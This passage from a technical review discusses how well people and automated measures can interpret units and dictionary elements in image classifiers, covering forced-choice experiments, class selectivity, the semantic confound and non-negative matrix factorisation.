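where m_with and m_without are the unit's mean activations with and without the named thing, and SD is the standard deviation of its activation over all images. Take the earlier goldfish unit, with means of 3.0 and 0.1 and a class selectivity index of 0.94. If goldfish are one image in 1,000 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation is only 0.31, and "goldfish" accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The unit really does prefer goldfish, but most of what it does happens on other photographs.

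Methods that use language models to write free-form descriptions did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions' uneven quality and to the methods' focus on the images that activate a unit most, which makes the descriptions too specific. The most accurate method was the only one designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations. Neurons in language models are hard to describe too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that, on most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much causal effect as randomly chosen ones.

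### When the class is a good description

For some late units, a class or a group of related classes is still the best short description. *Beyond Top Activations* describes a transformer unit that seems to respond only to Alpine ibexes and other mountain goats. It is one of several transformer units whose names reached correlations above 0.5.

Class names also describe units well compared with a larger vocabulary. In the automated check, names limited to ImageNet classes or broader groups, such as "bird", averaged 0.27 for the transformer. Adding thousands of other nouns and the labels from Network Dissection raised this only to 0.30. The increase was larger for the ResNet-50, from 0.18 to 0.24. Network Dissection's own names scored 0.03 for the transformer and 0.12 for the ResNet-50. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen,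 Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that Network Dissection's labels lack the animal species needed to describe late units. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because Network Dissection fits only a unit's strongest activations and needs activation maps, which the transformer units do not have.

Several classes together often describe a unit better than one. Oikarinen and Weng describe units with weighted sums, such as

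2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each term stands for the probability that the picture shows that thing. With an average of about four class or group names per unit, the correlation for the ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The transformer needed only about two names per unit to reach 0.32. In one ResNet-50 unit, different kinds of birds dominated at different levels of activation, so "bird" describes most of its range.

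Ablation can also support a class name. Zhao and colleagues found a unit whose removal lowered accuracy on guacamole by 84%. Their method had named the unit "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", which describes guacamole. If a unit adds up many signs of a class, any of which can activate it, there may be no narrower visual pattern to name. For example, the output unit for bell peppers responds to red, yellow and green ones, alone or in groups.

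But these correlations come from ordinary photographs, in which an ibex usually has its large, ridged horns. A unit that detected only the horns could correlate with "ibex" almost as well as a unit that combined horns, coat and body shape. The label "ibex" would predict either unit's response to most new photographs of the same kind, but not its response to a young ibex without visible horns or to a pair of horns on a wall.

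## How well do people understand units in later layers?

Someone who understands what a unit detects should be able to predict which new photographs will activate it. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people example images for a unit and asking them to make these predictions. People do well on the easiest version of the task, in both early and late layers, but much worse when the task requires more precise knowledge of the unit.

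### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most of the later experiments build on. One side of the screen shows nine images that excite a unit strongly, and the other shows nine that excite it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that should also excite the unit strongly. Participants rate their confidence from 1 to 3, take as long as they like, and see the correct answer after each choice. They are not told which layer the unit is in, and those without a technical background are told only that some images are the "favorite images" of a computer program.

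The units were channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. For each unit, the researchers ranked ImageNet's validation photographs by activation and took natural images from both ends of the ranking. The strongly exciting images all came from the top 110. Because they recorded activations before the ReLU, the bottom of the ranking held the photographs with the most negative activations rather than arbitrary photographs with zero activation. They chose such extreme images to measure the best performance people could reach.

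In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural photographs as examples and in 82% with synthesised images. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Natural photographs also made people more confident and almost four seconds faster per correct answer. This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Supporters of synthesised images often argue that these show more precisely what a unit responds to.

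Guessing contributes a good deal to such scores. If a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

and so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 92% then corresponds to knowing the answer 84% of the time, and 82% to knowing it 64% of the time. Real knowledge is rarely all or nothing, but the formula helps in comparing scores that start from 50%.

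In a second experiment, with 80 units and 23 people, accuracy was 91% for natural examples and 72% for synthesised ones. The 13 participants without a technical background did about as well as the experts. When people saw just one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, accuracy fell to 73% and 64%. A few participants explained why the weakly exciting images helped so much. If one of the two new photographs clearly resembled those images, the other had to be the answer, so people can choose correctly without knowing what excites the unit.

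Borowski and colleagues found no clear trend across the nine layers, though the earliest and the last seemed slightly harder than the rest. Their comparison between layers is rough, because each unit received only ten answers for each type of example. The type of example can also matter a lot. For one unit in the last layer, four of ten people chose correctly with natural examples and nine of ten with synthesised ones. In the ratings for Network Dissection, people agreed most often about units in the last convolutional layer, but they only had to say whether a phrase fit a set of images.

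When the researchers looked at individual units, the easy ones seemed to correspond to clear shapes or object parts, with contrasts such as dogs against humans or food against cats. The difficult ones had examples that varied widely or shared patterns that matched no familiar concept. The researchers also said they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

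### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how a unit's activation changes when something covers part of a photograph, because people can choose between a fish and a dog without knowing which part of the fish activates the unit.

The experiment used a photograph that strongly excites the unit. A program covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture, and recorded the unit's activation for every possible position of the square. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, one with the square in the position that gave the highest activation and one with it in the position that gave the lowest. With the help of nine example images, they had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

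This is a harder test of understanding because both copies show the same fish in the same pond. Suppose the unit detects scales, and the square covers the fish's side in one copy and its head in the other. Someone who has noticed the scales will choose the copy with the side visible, but someone who has noticed only that the examples show fish has no reason to prefer either. Knowing that the examples show fish can still be enough in some trials, such as when one square covers the fish and the other covers only water.

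Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers also did the task themselves.

| Example images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Natural and synthesised | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Examples of any kind improved accuracy by only six or seven points. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as people with examples. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gives 63% accuracy, and so does choosing the copy in which it hides the more uniform area. These rules work because units often respond to prominent parts of a picture, which also explains how people could reach 60% without examples.

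The task itself may cause part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size cannot always cover a feature neatly, and people tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the unit differed more. But lack of effort or expertise cannot explain much of the difficulty, since even the people who designed the experiment never scored above 73%.

The experiment covered two units in each of nine layers, too few for a reliable comparison of layers. For most units, accuracy was near or slightly above 50%. The easy unit shown in the paper came from the eighth layer, and its examples were varied but seemed to share a combination of yellow and black. The difficult unit came from the second layer, and neither its examples nor the test photographs made clear what it responded to. A unit in a later layer can therefore be easier to understand than one near the input, at least when it responds to something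 as visible as a colour combination.

### Nine models and 767 units

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to understand, since fewer features would have to share a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the original forced-choice task. Their nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images, others on 400 million.

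The study covered 767 units, and about 30 people judged each one. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants. They used the 76,000 that passed quality checks, which excluded people who, for example, failed obvious test questions or finished implausibly fast.

With natural examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and the two most modern architectures, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. The researchers sized the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Natural examples again helped more than synthesised ones in every model tested with both.

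In seven of the nine models, a layer's depth also had no significant correlation with how well people understood its units, as measured by their average accuracy. In the other two, a ResNet and a transformer trained in the manner of CLIP on 400 million captioned images, later layers were easier to understand, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 respectively. The same architectures trained on ImageNet alone showed much weaker correlations (0.16 and 0.26). Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand at the expense of earlier ones.

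### Less extreme photographs

The 80% applies only to photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation range. The examples and test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, and the photographs that strongly excited each unit came from its top 200 out of more than a million.

They then repeated the test for two models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained like CLIP. They kept the same examples but used less extreme test photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs, but about 12,000 photographs in the training set activate it even more.

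Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at lower ones. The researchers also tested synthesised examples for the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy with these was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the best understood in the harder ones.

A unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else further down, in which case the strongest examples would be irrelevant to the harder photographs. The researchers checked the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak, with no separate group of very high values. They concluded that the harder photographs probably test the same behaviour. But a smooth distribution is only weak evidence for this, because photographs of different subjects can produce overlapping ranges of activation.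 For example, Oikarinen and Weng's unit for snowmobiles and skis responded to dogs at lower activations. In either case, people who had seen only a unit's strongest examples could not predict much of its behaviour.

### Replacing people with a measure of similarity

Testing every unit this way would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet alone, so researchers have looked for a way to do without participants. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose whichever new photograph most resembled one of the nine strongly exciting examples. The program measured resemblance with LPIPS, which compares how two pictures activate the layers of an image classifier.

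For a ResNet-50 from the 2023 study, agreement between the program's choices and people's answers reached 0.71 in the early layers but was lower in the later ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no agreement and 1 is perfect. A measure of visual resemblance could therefore partly reproduce people's judgements about textures and colours, but it did less well for units that respond to objects.

The *Machine Interpretability Score*, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced, uses a similarity measure called DreamSim instead. DreamSim combines several large vision models, and its developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of examples E, with plus signs for the strongly exciting images and minus signs for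 the weakly exciting ones. The method calculates how much more each test photograph resembles the strong examples than the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

It then converts the difference between the two into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

Suppose the strongly exciting photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1 and the difference is 0.4, which favours the correct answer. If the difference were zero, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α determines how quickly p rises with the difference, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

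The score closely matched people's accuracy across the units in the 2023 study, with a correlation of 0.80. Even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because of chance variation among the roughly 30 answers per unit. Across model averages, the correlation was 0.98.

The researchers also used the score to predict how well people would understand untested units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

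### Depth and width on a larger scale

Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 models because they didn't have to pay participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of around −0.5. This suggests that units have become somewhat harder to understand as models have improved, although the much smaller human study had found no clear relationship for natural examples.

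In the larger sample, the average score falls over roughly the first fifth of a network, rises steadily after that, and drops again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and depth is 0.85, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of 30 groups of layers, which hides most of the variation between individual units. These averages differ fairly little, which may be why there was rarely an effect of depth in the human study, which used 84 units per model.

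Wider layers (those with more units than other layers of the same type in the network) also had higher scores, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of width could partly be an effect of depth, because later layers in convolutional networks usually have more channels. The pattern was also much weaker for batch normalisation layers.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic scores for how clear a unit's examples are and how many unrelated meanings they have, and compares these scores with people's judgements in user studies.

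### Does selectivity predict success?

These studies give only indirect evidence on whether class-selective units are the easiest for people to understand, because none of them compares the class selectivity index with people's accuracy for the same units. Such units might be the easiest, since their example images tend to share an obvious subject.

Comparing layers suggests that any effect of selectivity on human understanding is modest. In the ResNet-50 that Ranadive and colleagues trained, the mean selectivity index was far higher in the last block than in the first two. If selectivity strongly helped people, they should do much better in the later layers of such a network, but in the ResNet-50 of the 2023 study, the correlation between their performance and depth was only 0.16. However, features in later layers are also more complex, which could cancel out an advantage from selectivity.

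The Machine Interpretability Score also changes during training much as class selectivity does. In another ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then slowly declined, as selectivity did in most blocks of Ranadive and colleagues' network. Selective units might therefore be easier to understand, but many properties of a network change during the first pass, and neither study followed both measures in the same units.

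In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a related property, how rarely a unit is active. They expected rarely active units to be easier for people to understand because such units might respond to something very specific. They measured how much of a unit's activation map was inactive on average, and for how many images the whole map was inactive. Both measures were at most weakly related to people's accuracy. However, rarely active units are not necessarily class-selective, because a unit could respond to only one photograph in a hundred and those photographs could come from dozens of classes.

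Another experiment by Klindt and colleagues is more closely related to class selectivity. A program answered the forced-choice questions by matching colours, LPIPS features or class labels. Matching labels can work for a unit only if the photographs that strongly excite it often share a class. But the experiment cannot show whether class selectivity helps people understand units in later layers, because it had no human participants and used an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Class selectivity is usually low in early layers.

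*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis at the Swiss university EPFL, provides the most direct comparison of selectivity with human judgements. It examines ten units in the last convolutional block of a CLIP ResNet, each with a known concept such as fire, sailboats or puppies. The thesis combines four measures into an "InterpScore": the unit's selectivity, its effect on the network's output, its stability when the images change slightly, and how often people recognise the concept in images that activate it.

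Selectivity was nearly the same for every unit, between 0.999 and 1.000, while human recognition ranged from 0.20 for puppies to 0.87 for fire. The selectivity scores are so close partly because Bocini chose the units for their high selectivity, and partly because of the measure, which is not the class selectivity index. This measure converts Cohen's d into essentially the probability that a random image of the concept excites the unit more than a random other image. A d of 4 gives 0.998 and a d of 8 gives practically 1, so units with very different d values get nearly the same score.

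The average of the three measures that do not involve people had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human recognition. Bocini takes this as better agreement than selectivity alone achieves, but selectivity is practically constant, so almost any measure that varies would do better. With only ten units, a correlation this large could also easily arise by chance (p = 0.35).

The human measure also differs from the forced-choice test. Participants named the main thing in each image, and some images were distorted or synthesised. A low score means people often failed to recognise puppies in these pictures, not that they failed to predict what would excite the unit. A better test would need people's predictions for units with a wide range of class selectivity. The public dataset from the 2023 study already contains predictions for 767 units, so someone could calculate the class selectivity index for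 those units and compare the two.

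## How can class knowledge replace understanding in these tests?

A person can do well in the forced-choice test by recognising the class of the example images, without finding out what the unit detects. Suppose that in a trial for the fish-scale unit, the nine photographs that excite it all show fish and the nine that do not all show dogs. The two new photographs show a tench and a beagle. A participant will pick the tench whether they have noticed the scales or only that the exciting images show fish. Someone who has looked only at the dogs can also answer correctly, by ruling out the beagle.

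Colin and colleagues named this problem the *semantic confound*. The two sets of images depict different things, so people can use that difference to answer correctly without understanding the unit. In their example, the images that fail to excite a ResNet-50 unit show monkeys. It is easy to see that the unit is not a monkey detector, but hard to say what the images that do excite it have in common. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a unit that is clearly not a corn detector, and reports above-chance scores even with uninformative example images.

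Participants need even less knowledge to rule out the wrong photograph than to match the right one. Suppose the fish-scale unit also responds to artichokes, and the two new photographs show an artichoke and a beagle. A participant looking for fish would find no match, but could still pick the artichoke by avoiding dogs.

The instructions do little to prevent such shortcuts. Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants what to look for, such as colours or shapes, because doing so could have biased the results. Participants also get feedback, so if sorting the pictures by animal keeps giving correct answers, they have no reason to look for scales. Colin and colleagues asked people to choose the photograph that shares visual elements with the exciting images. But a tench shares many visual elements with other fish, so people could follow this instruction and still sort by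 animal.

### Reading a score of 80%

The earlier formula for converting accuracy into knowledge assumed that people either know the answer or guess. The class shortcut adds another possibility. Let *f* be the share of trials in which a person identifies the feature, and let *c* be the share of the remaining trials in which the class alone gives the answer. If the person guesses in all other trials, then

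accuracy = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)/2

With an accuracy of 80%, (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*) must be 0.4, but many combinations of *f* and *c* satisfy this.

| Trials that the class gives away (*c*) | Trials in which the person identifies the feature (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% |

A score of 80% could therefore come from people who usually identify the feature or from people who never do. To distinguish between these cases, an experiment has to change *c*, because adding participants would only make the estimate of the score more precise.

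### Why the problem should grow with depth

The shortcut works only if the exciting images share a recognisable category, which happens more often in later layers. For example, the exciting images for an early unit that detects dark-to-light edges at a certain angle might show a fence, a zebra and a laptop. Its unexciting images are just as mixed, so knowing the classes would not help anyone choose between two new photographs.

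Rafegas and colleagues counted the classes among each unit's top 100 image patches, and their counts allow a rough estimate of how fast the shortcut becomes available. Suppose a test draws nine examples and one new photograph from such a set of 100, and each class contributes about the same number of images. The table shows how often the new photograph would share a class with at least one example.

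| Classes among the top 100 images | Chance of a shared class |
|---|---|
| 95 (about what random images would give) | 1% |
| 40 | 14% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 10 | 59% |

In Rafegas and colleagues' network, almost all units in the shallow layers would be near the top of this table, while the chance would be above 14% for more than half of those in the fifth layer. These percentages understate the problem, because people do not need an exact class match. If a unit's 20 classes were all dog breeds, for example, every new photograph from its top 100 would show a dog.

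Features may also become harder to separate. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that a classifier has to bring images of the same class together by its last layer, so different features of the class blend along the way. An early layer may treat a fish's scales and fins quite differently, but near the output both mainly signal "fish", and a unit that responds to one is likely to respond to photographs that show the other. Even a participant who looks for the unit's feature may then be unable to tell which one it is.

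As the previous section described, people did about equally well in early and late layers of most of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. Their understanding could still have declined steeply if class knowledge made up the difference. Suppose that knowing the class is enough to solve 10% of the otherwise unsolved trials in an early layer and 50% in a late one. If accuracy is 80% in both, then by the formula above people identify the feature in 56% of the trials in the early layer but only 20% in the late one.

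### An experiment on units and dictionary elements

Colin and colleagues set out to test whether people understand dictionary elements better than single units. They discovered the confound while adapting the forced-choice test, and then tried to remove it. They posted the first version of the study as *Local vs distributed representations* in 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026.

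The third experiment differs between the two versions. In the first version, it replaced four of the nine photographs in each panel with synthesised images, while in the final version it tests a second network, VGG16. Only the first version concludes that the network relies more on dictionary elements than on single units. The results below come from the final version, except for two analyses that appear only in the first.

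The researchers recruited 481 people online and collected 16,835 responses. After checks on attention and understanding of the task, 133, 130 and 129 participants remained in the three experiments. In one check, a new photograph was also among the nine exciting examples, so anyone who looked carefully could answer correctly.

Each participant judged either 40 single units or 40 dictionary elements. The 80 ResNet-50 units came from earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues and spanned 43 layers across the network's four blocks. The researchers prepared ten trials with different photographs for each unit, so that the results would not depend on a single set.

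They measured the share of people who find the photograph that belongs with the images that excite the unit, and they call this *visual coherence*. They treat it as a proxy for how interpretable a feature is, but photographs of fish can look coherent no matter which feature of the fish the unit detects.

### How matrix factorisation finds the elements

Colin and colleagues obtained the dictionary elements with CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method. CRAFT uses *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which splits a table of activations into a few parts that add together.

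The table has a row for each photograph and a column for each unit in the layer. Here is an example with three photographs and three units.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a fish | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fish in a pond | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Empty pond | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two patterns of activation, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), are enough to rebuild the whole table. The close-up is twice the first, the empty pond is twice the second, and the fish in the pond is one of each. A person who looked at the photographs might call these patterns "scales" and "water", but the method doesn't supply these names. Unit 2 takes part in both patterns, so its activation alone is ambiguous. It is 2 for all three photographs, which makes the unit seem to respond to nothing in particular.

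In general, the method looks for two smaller tables, Z and D, such that

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where A is the table of activations. Each column of D is a dictionary element, and gives the weight of every unit in that element. Each row of Z describes one photograph by how much of each element it contains. The method chooses both tables to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, on the condition that no entry is negative.

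Without this condition, the parts could cancel each other out. The example table can also be rebuilt from the rows "fish in a pond" and "empty pond", because the close-up is exactly twice the former minus the latter:

2·(2, 2, 3) − (0, 2, 6) = (4, 2, 0)

This is arithmetically correct but explains a picture of a fish poorly. If parts can only be added, the method has to find parts that are present in the photographs. Fel and colleagues note that allowing only addition also tends to set many entries to zero, so each element involves few units and each photograph involves few elements.

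Finding the best Z and D together is hard, but finding the best value of one is easy when the other is fixed. The program therefore alternates between the two until the error stops falling. This leads to a good solution but not necessarily the best one, and in general more than one pair of tables fits equally well. The elements usefully describe the activations, but another run might therefore describe them a little differently.

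For each ResNet-50 unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the whole layer's activations for each photograph. They then factorised this table of activations into two smaller tables, using ten elements. In a layer with 2,048 channels, the original table has 614,400 numbers and the two smaller ones have 23,480 in total, or about 4% as many. The elements can only reproduce the activations well if they capture patterns that recur in many photographs.

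Of the ten elements, the researchers kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs, so each unit had exactly one element to be compared with. They ranked images by their activation on this element and built the trials as they had for single units. The method requires non-negative activations, so they replaced units from convolutional layers with the matching channels of the following batch normalisation layer.

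Factorisation does not remove the confound. If all 300 photographs show fish, the most frequent element may well represent something that nearly all fish photographs share. People could then recognise its class as easily as the original unit's.

### Matching the classes

The second experiment kept the exciting images of the first but chose the unexciting ones by class. This is the *class-matched control*.

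For every trial, a program looked up the ImageNet labels of the exciting images, then searched the 400 least exciting images for ten with the same mixture of labels, nine for the panel and one for the choice. If the exciting images showed six goldfish and four tench, the program looked for six goldfish and four tench that hardly excited the unit. A participant would then see goldfish and tench on both sides, so knowing the class would no longer help. The scales might still help if the exciting images showed them clearly and the others showed fish in murky water.

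Such exact matches are hard to find. The 400 least exciting images are 0.8% of the validation set, so if the set's 50 goldfish photographs were spread evenly over the ranking, on average 0.4 of them would be among the 400. A unit that prefers goldfish should have even fewer there.

When the program could not find ten matching images, it replaced each label with a broader one and searched again. The broader labels came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from specific to general and from which ImageNet takes its classes. One step up from "goldfish" is "cyprinid", a family of fish that also includes the tench. The program went up at most three steps, which for "goldfish" leads to "soft-finned fish", a group that also includes eels and salmon. Only one unit had no possible match, and the researchers excluded it.

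Broader labels weaken the control. If the exciting images are goldfish and the matched images are eels and salmon, both sets show soft-finned fish, but a participant can still sort them without noticing scales. The steps to broader labels are also uneven. Two steps from "Chihuahua" lead to "dog" and a third goes beyond dogs, whereas three steps from "golden retriever" lead only to "hunting dog". Two trials with the same nominal level of control can therefore differ greatly in how much the category still helps participants sort the images.

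Even an exact match would control only for the class. Photographs of goldfish differ in their backgrounds, their distance from the camera and the number of fish. If the exciting photographs are all close-ups, a participant can answer correctly by choosing the close-up, whether the unit detects scales, eyes or large orange areas. This participant would at least have noticed a visual property that accompanies the unit's activation, but might still be wrong about which feature the unit detects.

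### What the control changed

The table gives the average accuracy in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Single units | Dictionary elements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no control | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, class-matched | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The 78.8% for single units without the control is reasonably close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the same network, although Colin and colleagues had swapped some of the units.

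On average, matching the classes did not lower people's scores sharply, as it should have if they had relied heavily on the class. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for single units and rose by 1.6 points for dictionary elements, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points around each average. The slight rise may well be due to chance, or matched images may make some features easier to spot, because when both panels show fish, any difference between them is more likely to be the feature.

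However, the averages cover all layers, and the confound should mainly affect the last ones. The block-level results in *Local vs distributed representations* fit this prediction. In the last block, people did much worse on single units with the control than without it, while results for the other blocks changed little. People scored 8.2 points higher on dictionary elements than on single units there without the control, and 17.1 points higher with it.

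A change of this kind has little effect on an average over the whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the wide later layers would not dominate the sample. The last block contains 3 of the 16 modules in ResNet-50's four blocks, so about 15 of the 80 units probably came from it. If accuracy for these 15 fell by ten points and nothing else changed, the overall average would fall by only 1.9 points. The observed fall of 2.6 points is therefore compatible with a substantial effect in the last block.

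### How strong is the evidence?

In the first version, the researchers also combined the responses from the first two experiments to test whether the control had made a difference. They used a logistic regression that predicts whether each answer is correct and accounts for differences in participants' ability and units' difficulty. They found no significant difference between the experiments. The disadvantage of single units was also not significantly larger with the control than without it (p = 0.13).

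This result is weak evidence that the confound is unimportant, because the experiment can't distinguish a large drop in accuracy from no effect. The regression estimates that the control multiplied the odds of a correct answer for single units by about 0.63, relative to its effect on dictionary elements. Given the standard error, values from about 0.35 to 1.14 are plausible. For a unit that people get right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.35 would reduce accuracy to 58%, and multiplying them by 1.14 would raise it to 82%.

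The researchers also replaced the simple distinction between the two experiments with the level of control each trial had reached. A comparison of two models again slightly favoured the simpler one, in which the control affects single units and dictionary elements alike (9,116 against 9,120, where lower is better). The trials were spread unevenly over the levels, which makes the levels harder to compare.

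Both tests average over all four blocks, but the hypothesis is that the control matters more in the later blocks. A direct test would measure whether the control's effect on single units grows with depth. The fall in the last block suggests that it does, but the evidence comes from few units, and the researchers highlighted it after seeing the results for each block. A new experiment with many last-block units could answer this with fairly few resources, since it would not need the rest of the network.

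The second experiment may also have measured the effect of class knowledge inaccurately, because its control changed more than the classes. It drew the unexciting images from the bottom 400 instead of the bottom 20, so they were less extreme, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found that less extreme test photographs make the task harder. This could explain part of the fall in accuracy in the last block. It can't easily explain all of it, because the researchers made the same change for dictionary elements, and people's accuracy on those did not fall on average.

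A more serious problem is that the control works least well for strongly class-selective units, which need it most. The more selective a unit is for a group of classes, the fewer members of that group are among its least exciting images. The search then has to use broad categories, which leave more of the shortcut in place. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had "only partial success". Scores under the control may therefore still overstate understanding, particularly in the last block.

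The imperfect matching also affects the comparison between single units and dictionary elements. The program matched images separately for each unit and its element because different images excite them. If the matches were looser for the elements, class knowledge would have helped people more on those trials. The larger advantage of dictionary elements under the control is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if the images had been matched equally closely in both sets of trials.

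### Can people tell features apart within one class?

An earlier experiment by Fel and colleagues avoided the problem more completely, although they designed it to test something else. They showed people five small crops from photographs of the same class and asked them to find the intruder. Four strongly activated one dictionary element, and the fifth came from a different element. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT had found elements that seemed to represent the engine, the saw blade, the operator's head and the jeans, so a participant might see four blades and a pair of jeans.

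All five crops belong to the same class, so knowing the class does not help people find the intruder. Machine learning experts found it in 70% of cases and other people in 61%, while guessing would give 20%. If people guess among the five crops whenever they don't know the answer, the experts knew it in 63% of cases and the others in 51%. People can therefore often recognise what an element's images have in common even when the class does not help.

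Fel and colleagues then tried to reverse some of the blending near the output. They took the 10% of crops that most activated an element and factorised those crops' activations again in an earlier layer, which split the element into narrower ones. With the narrower elements, accuracy rose to 75% for experts and 67% for non-experts, though only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. This fits the idea that later layers combine features that people would find easier to understand separately.

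The experiment did not include single units, so it cannot show how well people understand them. It is also easier in one respect than the test with whole photographs, because a crop shows only a small part of the scene and people have much less searching to do to find the relevant region. An intruder can also stand out for any visible reason. Someone who sees four metal blades and a piece of blue cloth can pick the cloth as the intruder without knowing whether the element responds to metal, teeth or a long straight edge.

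### Depth under the control

When the classes were matched, people understood dictionary elements better in later layers. The correlations between depth and accuracy were 0.35 and 0.38 in the two networks. For single units, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.24, and Colin and colleagues found no reliable increase in understanding with depth.

The difference makes sense if later layers contain features that people recognise easily, such as parts of animals, but spread each one over several units. A factorisation could then recover the feature, while a person looking at one unit would see a mixture. This would also explain the fall in the last block, since with the control people could no longer use the class to answer questions about units they did not understand.

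But the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.38 means that depth accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy between elements, so many late elements are still hard to understand and many early ones are easy. Leftover class information could also contribute to the increase, because later elements tend to have more uniform classes and are harder to match. The correlations for dictionary elements would be stronger evidence if they came only from trials with exact class matches.

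### ResNet-50 and VGG16

The third experiment shows that the choice between units and elements can affect which network looks easier to understand. With matched classes, people scored practically the same on single units in ResNet-50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%). On dictionary elements, they scored 3.6 points higher in ResNet-50 (85.1%) than in VGG16 (81.5%).

Colin and colleagues explain this by how closely the dictionary elements align with single units. An element such as (3, 0, 0) involves only one unit, so a person looking at that unit sees the whole feature. An element such as (1, 1, 1) is spread over three units, each of which may also belong to other elements. On the researchers' measure of this alignment, ResNet-50 scored 0.40 and VGG16 scored 0.45. Features therefore seem to be spread over more units in ResNet-50 than in VGG16, and testing single units would miss more of what people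 could understand.

The lower alignment is consistent with more superposition in ResNet-50 but does not prove it, because a feature can involve several units without the network having more features than units. In the table of ponds and fish, for example, three units carried two patterns. The difference in alignment is small, and two networks are too few to show that alignment causes the difference in people's scores. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also differ in depth, width and the use of shortcut connections between layers, any of which could affect how people score.

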